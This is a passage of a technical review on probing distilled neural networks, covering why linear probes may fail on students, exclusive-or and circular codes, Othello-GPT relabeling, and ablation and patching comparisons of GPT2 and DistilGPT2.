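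The students learned from the images. Their scores rose with the number of training images, and students trained on random noise did not improve. Students trained on a different collection of photographs, TinyImageNet, did just as well when probed on CIFAR-10, so the features they learned must reflect something common to natural images.

The students' starting weights also mattered. Most students began with almost exactly the teacher's weights, where the loss is already near its minimum of zero. Training still moved them away, to weights where the loss was higher than at the teacher but the probe did better. Students with independent starting weights also improved, but less. Sarnthein and colleagues found that the loss rose steeply on one side of the teacher and gently on the other, and that the students on which the probe did better lay on the gentle side. They did not explain why only students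 that start near the teacher end up there.

The absolute scores are low, and an untrained teacher is easy to beat. These teachers had no task to perform, so the experiment does not show students matching their teachers in both accuracy and decodability. It does show that a student can score higher on a probe than an untrained network without having received knowledge from its teacher, because training on natural images can produce some of the improvement whatever the targets are.

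### Distilled features compared with label-trained ones

Unlike the bird and Pythia experiments, *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* compared students trained on the teacher's outputs with students trained on the correct labels, using the same architecture and settings for both. With only a tenth of the CIFAR-100 training images, the label-trained student classified 35.4% of test images correctly, and the distilled student scored 25.5 points higher. With all the images, the distilled student's advantage shrank to 2.1 points.

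The study froze each student's earlier layers and fitted a new logistic regression to its features using the whole dataset. The distilled students kept their advantage, so it did not come only from the output step, which is hard to fit well to few examples. Distillation had therefore made the classes more linearly decodable than label training had, at least when training data were scarce. However, these probes predicted the task label, and a student could improve on that while losing a concept such as crown colour.

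The study also compared the students' features with the teacher's using centred kernel alignment. For images, distilled students resembled the teacher more than students trained on labels did. Nielsen and colleagues found that students trained with a KL loss resemble the teacher less than students trained on logits do. The two findings are compatible, since the KL loss may preserve more of the teacher's structure than labels alone but less than logit matching.

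For language models, by contrast, the distilled student was often less similar to the teacher than a label-trained student was. A language student's decodable concepts may therefore come more from its training text than from its teacher, which would also fit the results for Pythia.

### Concept detectors in single units

Some research on vision models looks for concepts in single units, which are individual entries of the activation vector. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) identifies units that detect a recognisable object or part. It also shows that rotating the activation space can destroy these detectors without making the network worse at discriminating between inputs.

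Suppose one unit of a bird network is active only when the bird has a crest. Rotating the activation space by 45 degrees can spread this signal over two units, so that neither is a clean crest detector. A linear probe can still do as well as before by taking a weighted sum of the two. Han and colleagues (2023) studied concept detectors in distilled vision models, but a change in the number of detectors can accompany a rise, a fall or no change in linear decodability.

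### Distilled reasoning models

The best-known recent students are the distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, a language model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. According to *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), R1 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion at a time, while its students are ordinary Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion. DeepSeek fine-tuned these models on reasoning text written by R1, so they weren't trained to match R1's probabilities. They may also have kept many decodable concepts from their earlier training.

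In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied the same probing method to R1 and four of its Qwen students. The probe used the reasoning up to some point to predict which answer, A to D, the model would eventually give to a multiple-choice question. An ordinary linear probe on a single token's activations performed near chance at every layer and position, so they used an attention probe, which learns which tokens to weight most heavily and pools their activations before predicting the answer.

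On questions from a corrected version of the MMLU benchmark, the attention probe became accurate early in R1's reasoning. For the students with 7 to 32 billion parameters, its accuracy stayed flat until late in the text, then rose. For the smallest student, it began near chance and rose sharply in the second half. By the end, accuracy approached 100% for all models.

The size of the probe gap depends on when the researcher measures it. Boppana and colleagues suggest that larger models hold more of the required knowledge in their weights, and a smaller model may have no answer to decode until it has worked through the question. The early gap therefore probably doesn't mean that the students encode answers in a less accessible form. The near-perfect scores at the end are also weak evidence of shared internal structure, because by then the written reasoning often contains the answer.

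Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes on five of the R1 students to predict whether an intermediate answer was correct. They used the last layer's activations at the end of each stretch of reasoning that contained an answer. Many of the probes selected in their search over designs were purely linear. For the student based on Llama-8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.84 on competition mathematics problems, but a probe trained on school mathematics scored only 0.56 when tested on logic puzzles.

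Zhang and colleagues also probed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a related model that was not trained on R1's reasoning, and the probe did much worse. They suggest that training on long reasoning strengthens the signal. The comparison supports this but does not rule out other explanations, because each model was probed on its own text and the Instruct model's answers were much shorter. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), linear and non-linear probes for how a model responds to altered reasoning steps were about five points less accurate on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student than on Google's Gemma. Neither study probed R1 itself, so neither can measure a gap between teacher and student.

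### What differs from the bird experiment

The next table sets out the conditions of the main experiments.

| Study | Concept | Layer | Student's width | Training signal | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and colleagues, KL students on birds | Altered feature, of little use for naming the species | Last | 2 to 10, teacher 10 | KL divergence, not softened | Random |
| *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* | Kind of text, useful for predicting the next token | 12 of 24 | 128 to 1,024, teacher 1,024 | KL divergence at temperature 2 | Random |
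| Sarnthein and colleagues | Image class, unknown to the teacher | End of main body | Same as teacher | KL divergence from random outputs | Mostly close to the teacher's |
| *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, refitted heads | Image class, the task itself | Last before the output | Same or different | KL divergence at several temperatures | Random |
| Boppana and colleagues | Model's own final answer | Best for each model | Smaller models | Text written by the teacher | Pretrained |

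The bird experiment tested how the loss affects a large probe gap, and no other factor has had such a controlled test. The Pythia students also used a KL loss, but all six concepts remained linearly decodable in them, so a KL loss doesn't produce a gap in every setting. Their softer targets may have helped, but neither experiment varied the temperature and then probed for a concept.

Width made little difference to KL students in either experiment. Giving the bird students seven more dimensions than they needed for the species did not help them recover the feature. In the text experiment, the coarse concepts were no less decodable from students with one-eighth as many dimensions as the teacher. Width may still matter for rarer features, as the superposition argument predicts.

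A promising but unproven conjecture is that students remain as decodable as their teachers when the concept is relevant to the output. A student that treated French text as English would give high probability to the wrong words and have a large KL loss at almost every token. But a student trained to classify birds can identify a blue jay without using the colour of its crown. Ravichander and colleagues, however, found that tense stayed equally decodable whether or not the task required it, largely because of pretrained word vectors. Irrelevance to the task may therefore lead to a gap between student and teacher only when the student has no other source of the concept in an accessible form.

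One could test this by giving the bird teacher extra output labels that depend on the altered feature and distilling it again with the same KL loss. If relevance is what matters, the new students should keep the feature. The experiment would also need control students whose extra labels depend on something else, because adding labels changes how much information the outputs carry.

No one has tested how the choice of layer affects the result. The bird probes used the last layer and the Pythia probes used a middle one, and a concept could easily be linearly decodable in the middle of a network but not at the end. No one has varied the starting weights in the bird experiment either. Sarnthein and colleagues showed that starting a student near an untrained teacher's weights raises probe accuracy, but the effect may differ with a trained teacher.

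The probing tasks also differ in difficulty. The bird probe chose among 33 features, whereas each text probe made a yes/no decision about a whole passage. A finer question about the text, such as which of 33 sports it describes, might have revealed a gap that the six yes/no questions did not. Distilled language models do sometimes fall behind their teachers on narrower questions. For example, probes for the next numeral were 17 points less accurate on DistilGPT2 than on GPT2.

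## What can cause a low probe score?

A linear probe can score low on a student for at least six reasons, only one of which is that the student has lost the information. The table lists them roughly from least to most work to check. Several can apply at once. Each check should cover both the teacher and the student, because the same fault can affect them differently.

| Cause | Example | Result that would identify it |
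|---|---|---|
| Too little probe data | 100 labelled sentences, few of which mention gender | The score rises as the researcher adds labelled examples |
| Wrong layer or token position | Probing the last layer for a concept that is readable only in the second | A linear probe succeeds elsewhere in the network |
| Low variance | The concept shifts the activations by a hundredth of their usual spread | A linear probe succeeds after rescaling, or with a weaker penalty on large weights |
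| Concept defined in the wrong terms | Labelling pieces black or white when the network tracks whose they are | A linear probe succeeds on the relabelled concept |
| Non-linear code | The concept is the exclusive-or of two features | A non-linear probe succeeds where linear probes fail, and beats its own controls |
| Information absent | Birds with red and blue crests produce the same activations | No probe beats the baselines, even with ample data |

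### Too little probe data

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, treat a weak probe score as a problem of statistical power. They probed six language models for gender, race, religion and age in short sentences. When every sentence contained a marker such as "man" or "woman", linear probes had an AUROC of 1.000 for all 24 pairs of model and attribute. When only 30% of the sentences in each set of 300 had a marker and the rest had random labels, the AUROC for the same models fell to between 0.67 and 0.73.

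Most of that drop is due to sentences without a marker. AUROC is the share of pairs, each with one positive and one negative sentence, that the probe ranks correctly. Both sentences have a marker in 9% of pairs, and the probe ranks these correctly. Exactly one has a marker in 42% of pairs, and the probe can rank these correctly too because unmarked sentences lie roughly midway between the two groups. Neither has a marker in the remaining 49%, so the probe can only guess and on average gets half of them right. The best possible AUROC for any kind of probe is therefore $0.09 + 0.42 + 0.245 = 0.755$. Hai and Li attribute the remaining shortfall of 0.03 to 0.08 to fitting the probe on limited data.

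A small test set adds uncertainty of its own. If the activations contain nothing about the concept, the AUROC on $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative test cases varies around 0.5 with standard deviation

$$\sigma_0 = \sqrt{\frac{n_+ + n_- + 1}{12\, n_+ n_-}}$$

With 100 test cases, half of them positive, the standard error of the AUROC when there is no signal is 0.058. For an 80% chance of detecting a signal at the usual 5% significance level, the true AUROC must be about 0.64 with 100 cases, 0.58 with 300, and 0.55 with 1,000. A score of 0.55 on 100 cases is therefore consistent with either no signal or a useful one, and Hai and Li recommend reporting such a result as underpowered.

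Cross-validation makes the uncertainty larger than the formula implies, because the probes for different folds share training labels. Hai and Li found that it raised the standard deviation by 17% to 31% on pure noise. When they also treated five reshuffles of the same data as independent experiments, a test with an intended false positive rate of 5% had an actual rate of 22% to 37%.

The composition of the training data matters as well as its size. Hai and Li resampled one training set so that gender labels correlated with whether a sentence described a profession or a personality trait. On balanced test data, the AUROC fell from 0.699 to 0.615. The size of the drop is uncertain because they drew only one sample at each strength of correlation. But a probe that learns to rely on such a correlation will score lower on data that lacks it.

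A shortage of data probably does not explain the KL student's low score in the bird experiment, which had thousands of images and an embedding of only ten dimensions. It is a bigger concern when a researcher has a few hundred labelled examples and activations with thousands of dimensions.

### Wrong layer or token position

Hai and Li also probed every layer of GPT-2 Small and BERT. With few markers in the data, the last layer was never the best. The best layer beat it by 0.9 to 6.0 points of AUROC and was layer 1 or 2 in five of eight cases. They explain that the markers are individual words, and word identity is easiest to read early in the network. More abstract concepts may become readable only later, so the result supports checking all layers rather than defaulting to early ones.

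A probe on a language model can also score low because of which tokens it reads. Suppose a concept shifts the activations by 1 at a single token of a 50-token passage, and every token has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging over the passage reduces the shift to 0.02 but the noise only to 0.14, which makes the signal-to-noise ratio seven times lower than at that token. But probing a single token can miss information spread over many tokens, as with the reasoning models that Boppana and colleagues probed.

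Reporting the best score from many layers favours deeper networks. If a teacher has 24 equally informative layers and each score has an independent error of 1.5 points, the best score will be about 2.9 points too high. For a student with 6 such layers, it will be about 1.9 points too high, so choosing the best layer creates a one-point gap by itself. The real bias is smaller because scores at neighbouring layers are correlated. A researcher can avoid this bias by choosing the layer on one set of inputs and measuring accuracy on another.

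### Signal with low variance

A network can compute a concept reliably while devoting very little of its activations' variance to it. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to compute several features of the same input, on tasks designed to give the features equivalent roles. The networks learned all the features equally well, but those that were simpler or learned earlier tended to take up more of the variance.

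Low variance does not in itself prevent linear decoding. What matters is the distance between the two classes relative to the noise in the same direction. Hai and Li measure this with the Mahalanobis separation $s$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the class averages and $\Sigma$ is the covariance within each class:

$$s^2 = \Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \Delta$$

If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, the best AUROC is $\Phi(s/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For example, activations could have 100 coordinates, 99 of which are unrelated to the concept and have a standard deviation of 1. In the last coordinate, the class means are 0.02 apart and the standard deviation within each class is 0.005. The concept accounts for about a millionth of the total variance, but $s = 0.02/0.005 = 4$, so the best linear probe has an AUROC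 of over 0.997.

A real probe may miss this direction because researchers usually penalise large weights. To separate the class averages by 6 on the logistic scale, the probe needs a weight of 300 on the last coordinate. If the averages were 2 apart, a weight of 3 would be enough. The usual penalty on squared weights is therefore 10,000 times as large for the low-variance concept. Rescaling each coordinate to unit variance solves the problem here, but not when the concept is spread thinly over many coordinates that mostly encode other information. In that case the researcher can weaken the penalty, or whiten the activations, which gives every direction the same variance. Both make overfitting more likely, so they require more data.

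Hai and Li tried to predict which concepts would be easy to probe. Their predictor was the share of the activations' variance that lies along the direction of greatest variance, which can be computed without labels. Among datasets with the same proportion of marked sentences, its rank correlation with the actual probe scores ranged from −0.34 to 0.36, because variance unrelated to the concept obscured the signal. The separation $s$, which accounts for this noise, had a correlation of 0.85 when 30% of sentences had markers.

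A fair comparison of a teacher and student requires choosing the probe's regularization penalty separately for each network, using validation data. The student might compute a concept as well as the teacher but learn it later in training, so that the concept accounts for less of the variance in its activations. The same penalty would then lower the student's probe score more than the teacher's.

### The exclusive-or of two features

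For some concepts, no linear probe is reliable, however much data there is. The smallest example has two activations, each either 1 or −1, and a concept that is present when their signs differ (the exclusive-or of the signs). The concept is present at $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ and absent at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and all four points are equally common. The crested birds in the earlier two-dimensional student have this same arrangement, rotated by 45 degrees.

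As with those birds, the best logistic regression has all its weights at zero and gives every point a probability of one half. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is then proportional to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1,1) + (-1,-1)\right] - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1,-1) + (-1,1)\right] = (0,0)$$

The gradient for the constant is also zero. Since the loss is convex, this is the global minimum, and the probe's accuracy is 50%.

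A linear threshold chosen for accuracy instead of log-loss can do better. Predicting "present" whenever $h_1 + h_2 < 1$ is right for three of the four points, or 75%, and no straight line classifies all four correctly. A probe that also takes the product $h_1 h_2$ as an input is right every time, because the product is −1 exactly when the signs differ. The three scores of 50%, 75% and 100% come from the same activations, so any report of a probe's accuracy should also state its loss and inputs.

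Unequal frequencies can hide the problem. If $(1,1)$ makes up 10% of the data and each of the other points 30%, logistic regression misclassifies only the rare point and reaches 90% accuracy, even though the code is still an exclusive-or. A researcher who saw 90% for the teacher and 50% for the student might conclude that the student had lost the concept, when the only difference was how often each combination of features occurred. Breaking accuracy down by combination would reveal this, because the teacher's probe would get every example of one combination wrong.

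### Othello-GPT and the choice of labels

An exclusive-or can also arise because the researcher chose the wrong concept. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a small language model trained on the move lists of Othello games. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board and flip each other's discs. The model learned to predict legal moves without being shown the board's state. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty, to test whether the model nevertheless kept track of the board.

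Linear probes had an error rate of about 20% at the best layer. Their error rate was over 25% on an untrained copy of the network, so training the network appeared to have made little difference. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong on less than 2% of squares. These results suggested that the model represented the board non-linearly.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed only the labels, classifying each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, the error of a linear probe fell below 1% in the later layers, so the board had been linearly decodable all along.

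The exclusive-or explains why the linear probe failed on the original labels. Let $m$ be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let $t$ be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black exactly when $m \times t = 1$. A linear probe can't compute this product, even if the network represents both $m$ and $t$ linearly. The probe can still recognise empty squares, which helps to explain why its error was about 20% and not much higher. On black's turns, "black" and "mine" are the same label, so a linear probe fitted only to those turns should succeed.

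The "mine" and "yours" labels suit the task because the legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player to move, and the colours themselves matter little. A student could likewise represent different features from its teacher. Suppose a teacher represents whether a bird's crown is black or white, while its student represents whether the back is black or white and whether the crown matches it. The student has all the information about the crown, but crown colour is an exclusive-or of the student's two features, which a linear probe can't compute from them. No one has reported such a student, but a researcher who probed both networks for whether the crown matches the back would find the gap reversed, with the student scoring higher.

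A researcher who tries enough new labels when relabelling will find one that a probe can decode by luck. To guard against this, the new label should be definable from the input without looking at the activations, and a probe should also decode it on fresh data. The "mine" and "yours" labels for Othello-GPT easily meet both requirements, because they follow from the rules of the game and a probe error below 1% is unlikely to be luck.

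### Magnitudes and circles

Other networks encode information non-linearly. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained networks to read a sequence one item at a time and then repeat it. The smallest networks stored the item at each position at a different order of magnitude, rather than in a different direction.

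A network can store two items in a single number so that a linear probe can reliably read only one of them. Let $a$ and $b$ each be 1 or −1, and let the network store $h = a + 0.1\,b$. The possible values of $h$, in order, are −1.1, −0.9, 0.9 and 1.1. The sign of $h$ gives $a$, so a linear probe can read it. At those same four values, $b$ is −1, 1, −1 and 1, so no single threshold on $h$ gets more than three of the four right. To decode $b$, one must first work out $a$, subtract it from $h$, and then read the sign of the result.

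Relabeling, which worked for Othello, doesn't help here. If we label the second item "same as the first" or "different from the first", the two "same" cases lie at the ends of the line and the two "different" cases lie in the middle. A single threshold on $h$ still can't separate them, although a threshold on $h^2$ can.

The larger networks that Csordás and colleagues trained did have linear representations. This difference by size makes the result relevant to distillation, because the student is often much smaller than the teacher. A student with too few dimensions might store several concepts in the same direction at different scales, and a linear probe would then find only the concept with the largest scale. But Csordás and colleagues did not distill their networks, and they trained them to repeat sequences, an unusual task that requires exact storage.

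Circular codes are an intermediate case. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Its interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B suggest that the models use these circles for sums such as "two days after Monday".

Whether a linear probe succeeds on a circular representation depends on what it has to predict. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced points on a circle, a probe with one weight vector per day can identify every day correctly. A linear regression that predicts the day's number from 0 to 6 explains only 66% of the variance, because days 6 and 0 are neighbours on the circle but have the most distant numbers. A regression that predicts the sine and cosine of the day's angle is exact. A yes/no probe for "Monday, Wednesday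 or Friday" is right for at most five of the seven days, because yes and no days alternate from Monday to Friday. A low score on one of these tasks therefore doesn't mean that the network lacks a clean representation of the day.

### What non-linear probes can settle

The obvious response to a failed linear probe is to try a more flexible one. Quadratic probes are the smallest step up, since they add products of pairs of activations, which is enough for the exclusive-or. A full quadratic probe on 768 activations has 296,065 coefficients, too many for most labelled datasets. Lee and Kondor therefore use a restricted form with a single product of two weighted sums:

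$$f(h) = \alpha\,(v_1^\top h + b_1)(v_2^\top h + b_2) + w^\top h + c$$

This probe has about 2,300 coefficients. For the exclusive-or, $v_1$ picks out the first activation, $v_2$ picks out the second, and $\alpha$ is negative. On a task about agreement between tokens, Lee and Kondor report that adding the single product to a linear probe raised AUROC by 16.8 to 20.0 points across several sizes of Pythia. If such a small addition helps this much, the researcher also learns something about how the network encodes the information, which a large neural probe would not reveal.

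Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, compared linear probes with neural probes that had two hidden layers. They used images of artificial shapes with two properties that took 14 values each, and trained the probes on only some of the combinations. For a ResNet-50 trained without labels using DINO, the linear probe scored 0.80 and the non-linear one 0.92 when the training data covered 93% of combinations. A researcher who used only the linear probe would have underestimated what the network's activations contain.

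The non-linear probe's advantage depended on the network and on the training data. When the probes were trained on 25% of combinations, the non-linear probe scored 0.67 on the DINO network, against 0.60 for the linear probe. On a ResNet-50 trained on labelled photographs, the non-linear probe did worse at that coverage, scoring 0.55 against 0.59. The tests appear to have used only combinations absent from the probe's training data, which would leave 14 at 93% coverage. Uselis and colleagues also chose the best stage of training by performance on the test set, which raises the scores of both kinds of probe and could raise the non-linear probe's more, because it is more flexible. The 12-point difference is good evidence of information that a linear probe misses, but its exact size is uncertain.

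With little data, a non-linear probe can easily do worse than a linear one. Hai and Li fitted three kinds of probe to 300 sentences in each of 72 settings. After they calibrated the test against pure noise, the linear probe detected the attribute in 69 settings, a small neural network in 53, and a support vector machine with a curved boundary in 46. The median AUROC was 0.015 lower for the neural network than for the linear probe, and 0.068 lower for the support vector machine. The neural network beat the linear probe by more than 0.005 in only four settings.

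These attributes were perfectly linearly decodable when every sentence had a marker, so a curved boundary could add little, and its extra flexibility was mostly a disadvantage. The figures show that a non-linear probe can miss information that a linear probe finds in the same data, so a non-linear probe's failure is weak evidence that the information is absent. They don't show that non-linear probes are generally worse.

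Curved structure doesn't guarantee that a non-linear probe will do better, either. In another experiment, Hai and Li placed two classes on a sphere and added noise in every direction, and non-linear probes did no better than linear ones. Even a detector that was given the exact sphere and measured distances along its surface had an AUROC of 0.934, compared with 0.933 for the linear probe, because the noise had destroyed the information that would have given a curved boundary an advantage.

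A high score from a non-linear probe may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the network computed, because a sufficiently flexible probe could learn to recognise a crest from the raw pixels. The control tasks and untrained baselines described earlier therefore matter even more here than for linear probes. If a non-linear probe passes these checks on the student, the student's activations contain the concept in a form that a linear probe can't read. Causal tests are still needed to show whether the student uses it.

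### When the information is gone

Absence of the information is the hardest cause to establish, because a better probe might always find it. Researchers can at best rule out the other causes one by one. Yao, Polesello and colleagues (2026) come close to doing so in *The Perception-Physics Paradox*, a study of tropical cyclones. They built a dataset, TC-Bench, from infrared satellite images and probed large vision models for the air pressure at the centre of each storm, which is lower in more intense storms.

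Linear probes did markedly worse on intense storms, those with a central pressure below 980 hectopascals. Yao and colleagues tested several explanations. They balanced the data so that intense storms were no rarer than others, replaced the model's single summary vector with an average over all regions of the image, and tried models trained on video. The probes still did worse on intense storms in each test.

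Errors were also higher on intense storms with non-linear probes. Yao and colleagues scaled the errors so that always guessing the average pressure would score about 1. On DINOv3, the best of the models under linear probing, the error of a two-layer neural probe rose from 0.382 on moderate storms to 0.473 on intense ones. The error of a more powerful transformer probe rose from 0.284 to 0.503. If the detail had been present but encoded non-linearly, the transformer probe should have helped most on the intense storms, but it did worse there than the two-layer probe.

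The poor scores could also mean that the images themselves don't reveal the pressure of intense storms. To check, Yao and colleagues trained an 18-layer network directly on the images, and its error on intense storms was 0.4. The vision models therefore seem to have discarded detail that was in the images. But the difference between 0.4 and 0.473 is modest, and the two errors are only roughly comparable, because the 18-layer network's error was scaled by the spread of pressures in its own test set and the probes' errors by the spread in the whole dataset.

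The activations for intense storms were also closer together and varied in fewer directions, with about 60% fewer effective dimensions. The information could have been lost, or it could survive as a low-variance signal. The failure of the non-linear probes makes a loss more likely, but those probes can miss small signals too.

A more direct test uses pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept. A researcher could recolour the crown in a bird photograph, run both versions through the teacher and the student, and measure how far the activations move. Edits of similar size that leave the bird unchanged, such as a slightly different sky, provide a baseline. The researcher should measure these distances relative to the noise in each direction, because otherwise a low-variance signal would look like no change. If the crown edit moves the teacher's embedding much further than the sky edit does,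 but both edits move the student's embedding about equally far, the student has discarded the colour by that layer. If the crown edit does have a distinct effect on the student's embedding but no probe can decode the colour, the effect probably differs from bird to bird, and the researcher should test other labels and non-linear codes before concluding that the information is lost.

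## What would show that the student uses a different mechanism?

Suppose a teacher and its student name birds equally well, and a probe for the crest succeeds on the teacher but fails on the student. Concluding that the student names birds in a different way requires two more assumptions. The first is that the student doesn't represent the crest at all, even in a form the probe can't read. The second is that the teacher's answers depend on its representation of the crest. If they don't, a student without that representation can still solve the task in the same way as the teacher.

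The 87-point gap in Nielsen and colleagues' bird experiment is very weak evidence that the KL students identify species by a different mechanism, because the altered features were almost useless for that task and nobody tested whether the teachers used them.

### When every probe fails

In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) defends a version of the inference from failed probes to a different mechanism. Yetman holds that an internal state represents a feature if it meets four conditions: it carries information about the feature, the network can use that information, using it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. Probes test the first two conditions and interventions test the others. If all attempted probes fail, Yetman takes this as strong but not conclusive evidence that the information is absent, and that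 the network is probably relying on something like a look-up table, which pairs stored inputs with stored outputs.

Yetman also warns that one probe's failure is poor evidence that a representation is absent, so inferring absence requires many probes of different kinds. Even then, a probe that nobody has tried might still find it. A researcher who fitted only linear probes for black and white discs might have concluded that Othello-GPT had no representation of the board.

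A missing feature also does not by itself show that the student uses a look-up table. A student that does not encode the crest may encode the shape of the beak and name the bird from that. Its mechanism would then differ from the teacher's, but it would not be a look-up table. A look-up table becomes likely only when probes fail for every feature that could support the task.

A look-up table should also fail on inputs unlike the ones it has stored. Li and colleagues tested this by retraining Othello-GPT without a quarter of the possible games, and it still chose legal moves 99.98% of the time on ordinary games. If a student failed every probe but did equally well on new combinations of features, it would be more likely that the probes had missed something than that the student was using a look-up table.

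Failure on new inputs does not prove the opposite, because a model that relies on a shortcut can also fail on them. Yetman cites work by McCoy and colleagues on BERT, which often judged that one sentence implied another if the second reused the first one's words. This rule works on many standard test sets but fails on sentences chosen to violate it. Success can also mislead, because a shortcut can happen to give the right answers on new inputs.

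### One computation in two codes

A claim about a network's mechanism is a claim about what causes its output, so two networks can share a mechanism but encode the information differently. Suppose a teacher that classifies birds stores whether the bird has a crest in one unit, as $c = 1$ (present) or $c = -1$ (absent), and its output step adds $2c$ to the logit for "waxwing". Its student stores two numbers $p$ and $q$, each 1 or −1, whose product is $c$, and a later layer multiplies them and adds $2pq$ to the same logit. If all four combinations of $p$ and $q$ are equally common, a logistic probe predicts the crest perfectly from the teacher's unit but only at chance from $p$ and $q$. But changing the crest from absent to present raises the waxwing logit by 4 in both networks.

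Whether these two mechanisms count as the same depends on the level of description. Both networks detect the crest and then favour the waxwing, but the student performs a multiplication that the teacher doesn't need. A claim that two mechanisms differ should therefore say whether they differ in the features they use, the computation they perform on those features, or the parts of the network that perform it.

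Two networks can also have equal probe scores but use different mechanisms. A second student could store $c$ in a single unit, as the teacher does, but give that unit a weight of zero in every later computation and recognise waxwings by the yellow tip of the tail. The crest probe would score 100% on both networks even though only the teacher uses the crest.

### Ablation and activation patching, step by step

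Ablation removes a component's contribution and measures the damage. In a language model, the component is usually an attention head or an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), the block in each layer that processes every token separately. The researcher first runs a set of prompts through the intact model and records a score. Haskins and Adams used the logit difference $\Delta\ell$, the logit of the correct token minus that of a chosen wrong one. The researcher then runs the prompts again, but replaces the component's activations with a fixed substitute and lets the later layers compute as usual. The substitute in their study was the average activation over corrupted prompts, which removes the information specific to the current prompt but stays close to values the later layers normally receive. The last step is to compare the scores:

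$$\Delta P = 100 \times \frac{\Delta\ell_{\text{ablated}} - \Delta\ell_{\text{intact}}}{|\Delta\ell_{\text{intact}}|}$$

If the logit difference falls from 6 to 4.5, the change is −25%.

Activation patching measures how far one component's information can bring back the answer in a run that fails. The researcher runs an intact prompt and saves its activations, then runs a corrupted version that lacks the information needed for the answer. The researcher then runs the corrupted prompt again, inserting the saved activation of one component at one token. If the logit difference is 6 on the intact prompt, 0 on the corrupted one and 1.5 after patching, the component has restored a quarter of the effect. Ablation instead tests whether the model needs the component.

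A null result from ablation is hard to interpret if the network has backups. Yetman compares this to a house that burns down after a grease fire and a lightning strike. Both were causes, but preventing only one would not have saved the house. The remedy is to ablate the suspected backups together as well as separately.

A positive result can also mislead, because one activation may carry several features, and an intervention aimed at one may damage the others. Yetman describes a control, proposed by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, that checks whether probes for the other features make much the same predictions after the intervention as before.

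A researcher can also combine the two methods by intervening along the direction a probe has found. Nanda and colleagues did this with Othello-GPT. When they changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" in the activations, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. This is much better evidence than the probe's accuracy alone that the model uses its representation of the board.

### Numeral sequences in GPT2 and DistilGPT2

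Haskins and Adams applied all three methods to a teacher and its student. Each prompt contained four numerals in increasing order, separated by other words, as in "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2", and the model had to supply the next numeral. The wrong token for the logit difference was the last numeral in the prompt.

They kept every component whose ablation lowered the logit difference by at least 20%, and called these components the model's circuit for the task. Ablating everything outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by only 19% in GPT2 and 20% in DistilGPT2. Ablating the circuit itself lowered it from 6.12 to −0.28 in GPT2 and from 3.75 to −0.31 in DistilGPT2. So in both models the circuit contains most of what matters for the task.

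The two circuits perform the same main steps in the same order. A detection head picks out the numerals, a mover head carries them to the final token, and a successor head attends to the last numeral to help produce the next one. The table gives the effect of ablating each head. The last two columns show the percentages converted into logits, using the intact models' logit differences of 6.11 and 3.75.

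| Head | Layer, teacher / student | Change, teacher | Change, student | Loss in logits, teacher | Loss in logits, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeral detection | 4 / 2 | −33.2% | −87.7% | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Numeral mover | 7 / 3 | −41.6% | −72.8% | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Successor | 9 / 4 | −34.9% | −77.6% | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Similar member detection | 1 / none found | −27.8% | – | 1.7 | – |

Haskins and Adams conclude that the student relies more heavily on each head and has fewer backups. The percentage losses support this strongly, but the losses in logits support it less. Ablating the mover head causes nearly the same loss in logits in both models, and the percentage is much larger for the student mainly because its baseline was smaller. The difference between the models is clearest for the detection head. Patching also pointed to a second detection head in the teacher's layer 4, probably a backup,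 which would explain why the teacher loses less when only the main one is ablated.

Patching supports the roles assigned to the heads. At the final token, the teacher's mover head restored 8.3 times as much as the next best head in its layer, and the student's restored 6.4 times as much. For the detection step, restoring the numerals' activations in the relevant attention layer raised the logit difference by 0.41 in the teacher and 0.49 in the student. These gains are small beside the intact models' logit differences of 6.11 and 3.75, so Haskins and Adams's claim that they prove the layer alone encodes the numerals seems too strong.

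Probe accuracy did not differ consistently between the teacher and the student. A probe for any single numeral reached 100% in both models, by layer 6 in the teacher and layer 4 in the student. A probe for the whole list, fitted to the final token, scored 70.1% at the teacher's mover layer and 59.9% at the student's. The largest gap was 17 points, for the next numeral, as described earlier. The interventions show much the same sequence of steps in both models, although a researcher who had seen only that gap might have suspected a different mechanism.

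The student and teacher differ in some details. The student's fourth MLP resembles the teacher's ninth and tenth, with cosine similarities of 0.63 and 0.69, and the correct numeral emerges at the matching depth in both models. Haskins and Adams infer that the student has merged those two MLPs into one. This evidence is weaker than the ablations, because cosine similarity compares activation vectors entry by entry, and the entries of two networks' vectors need not correspond.

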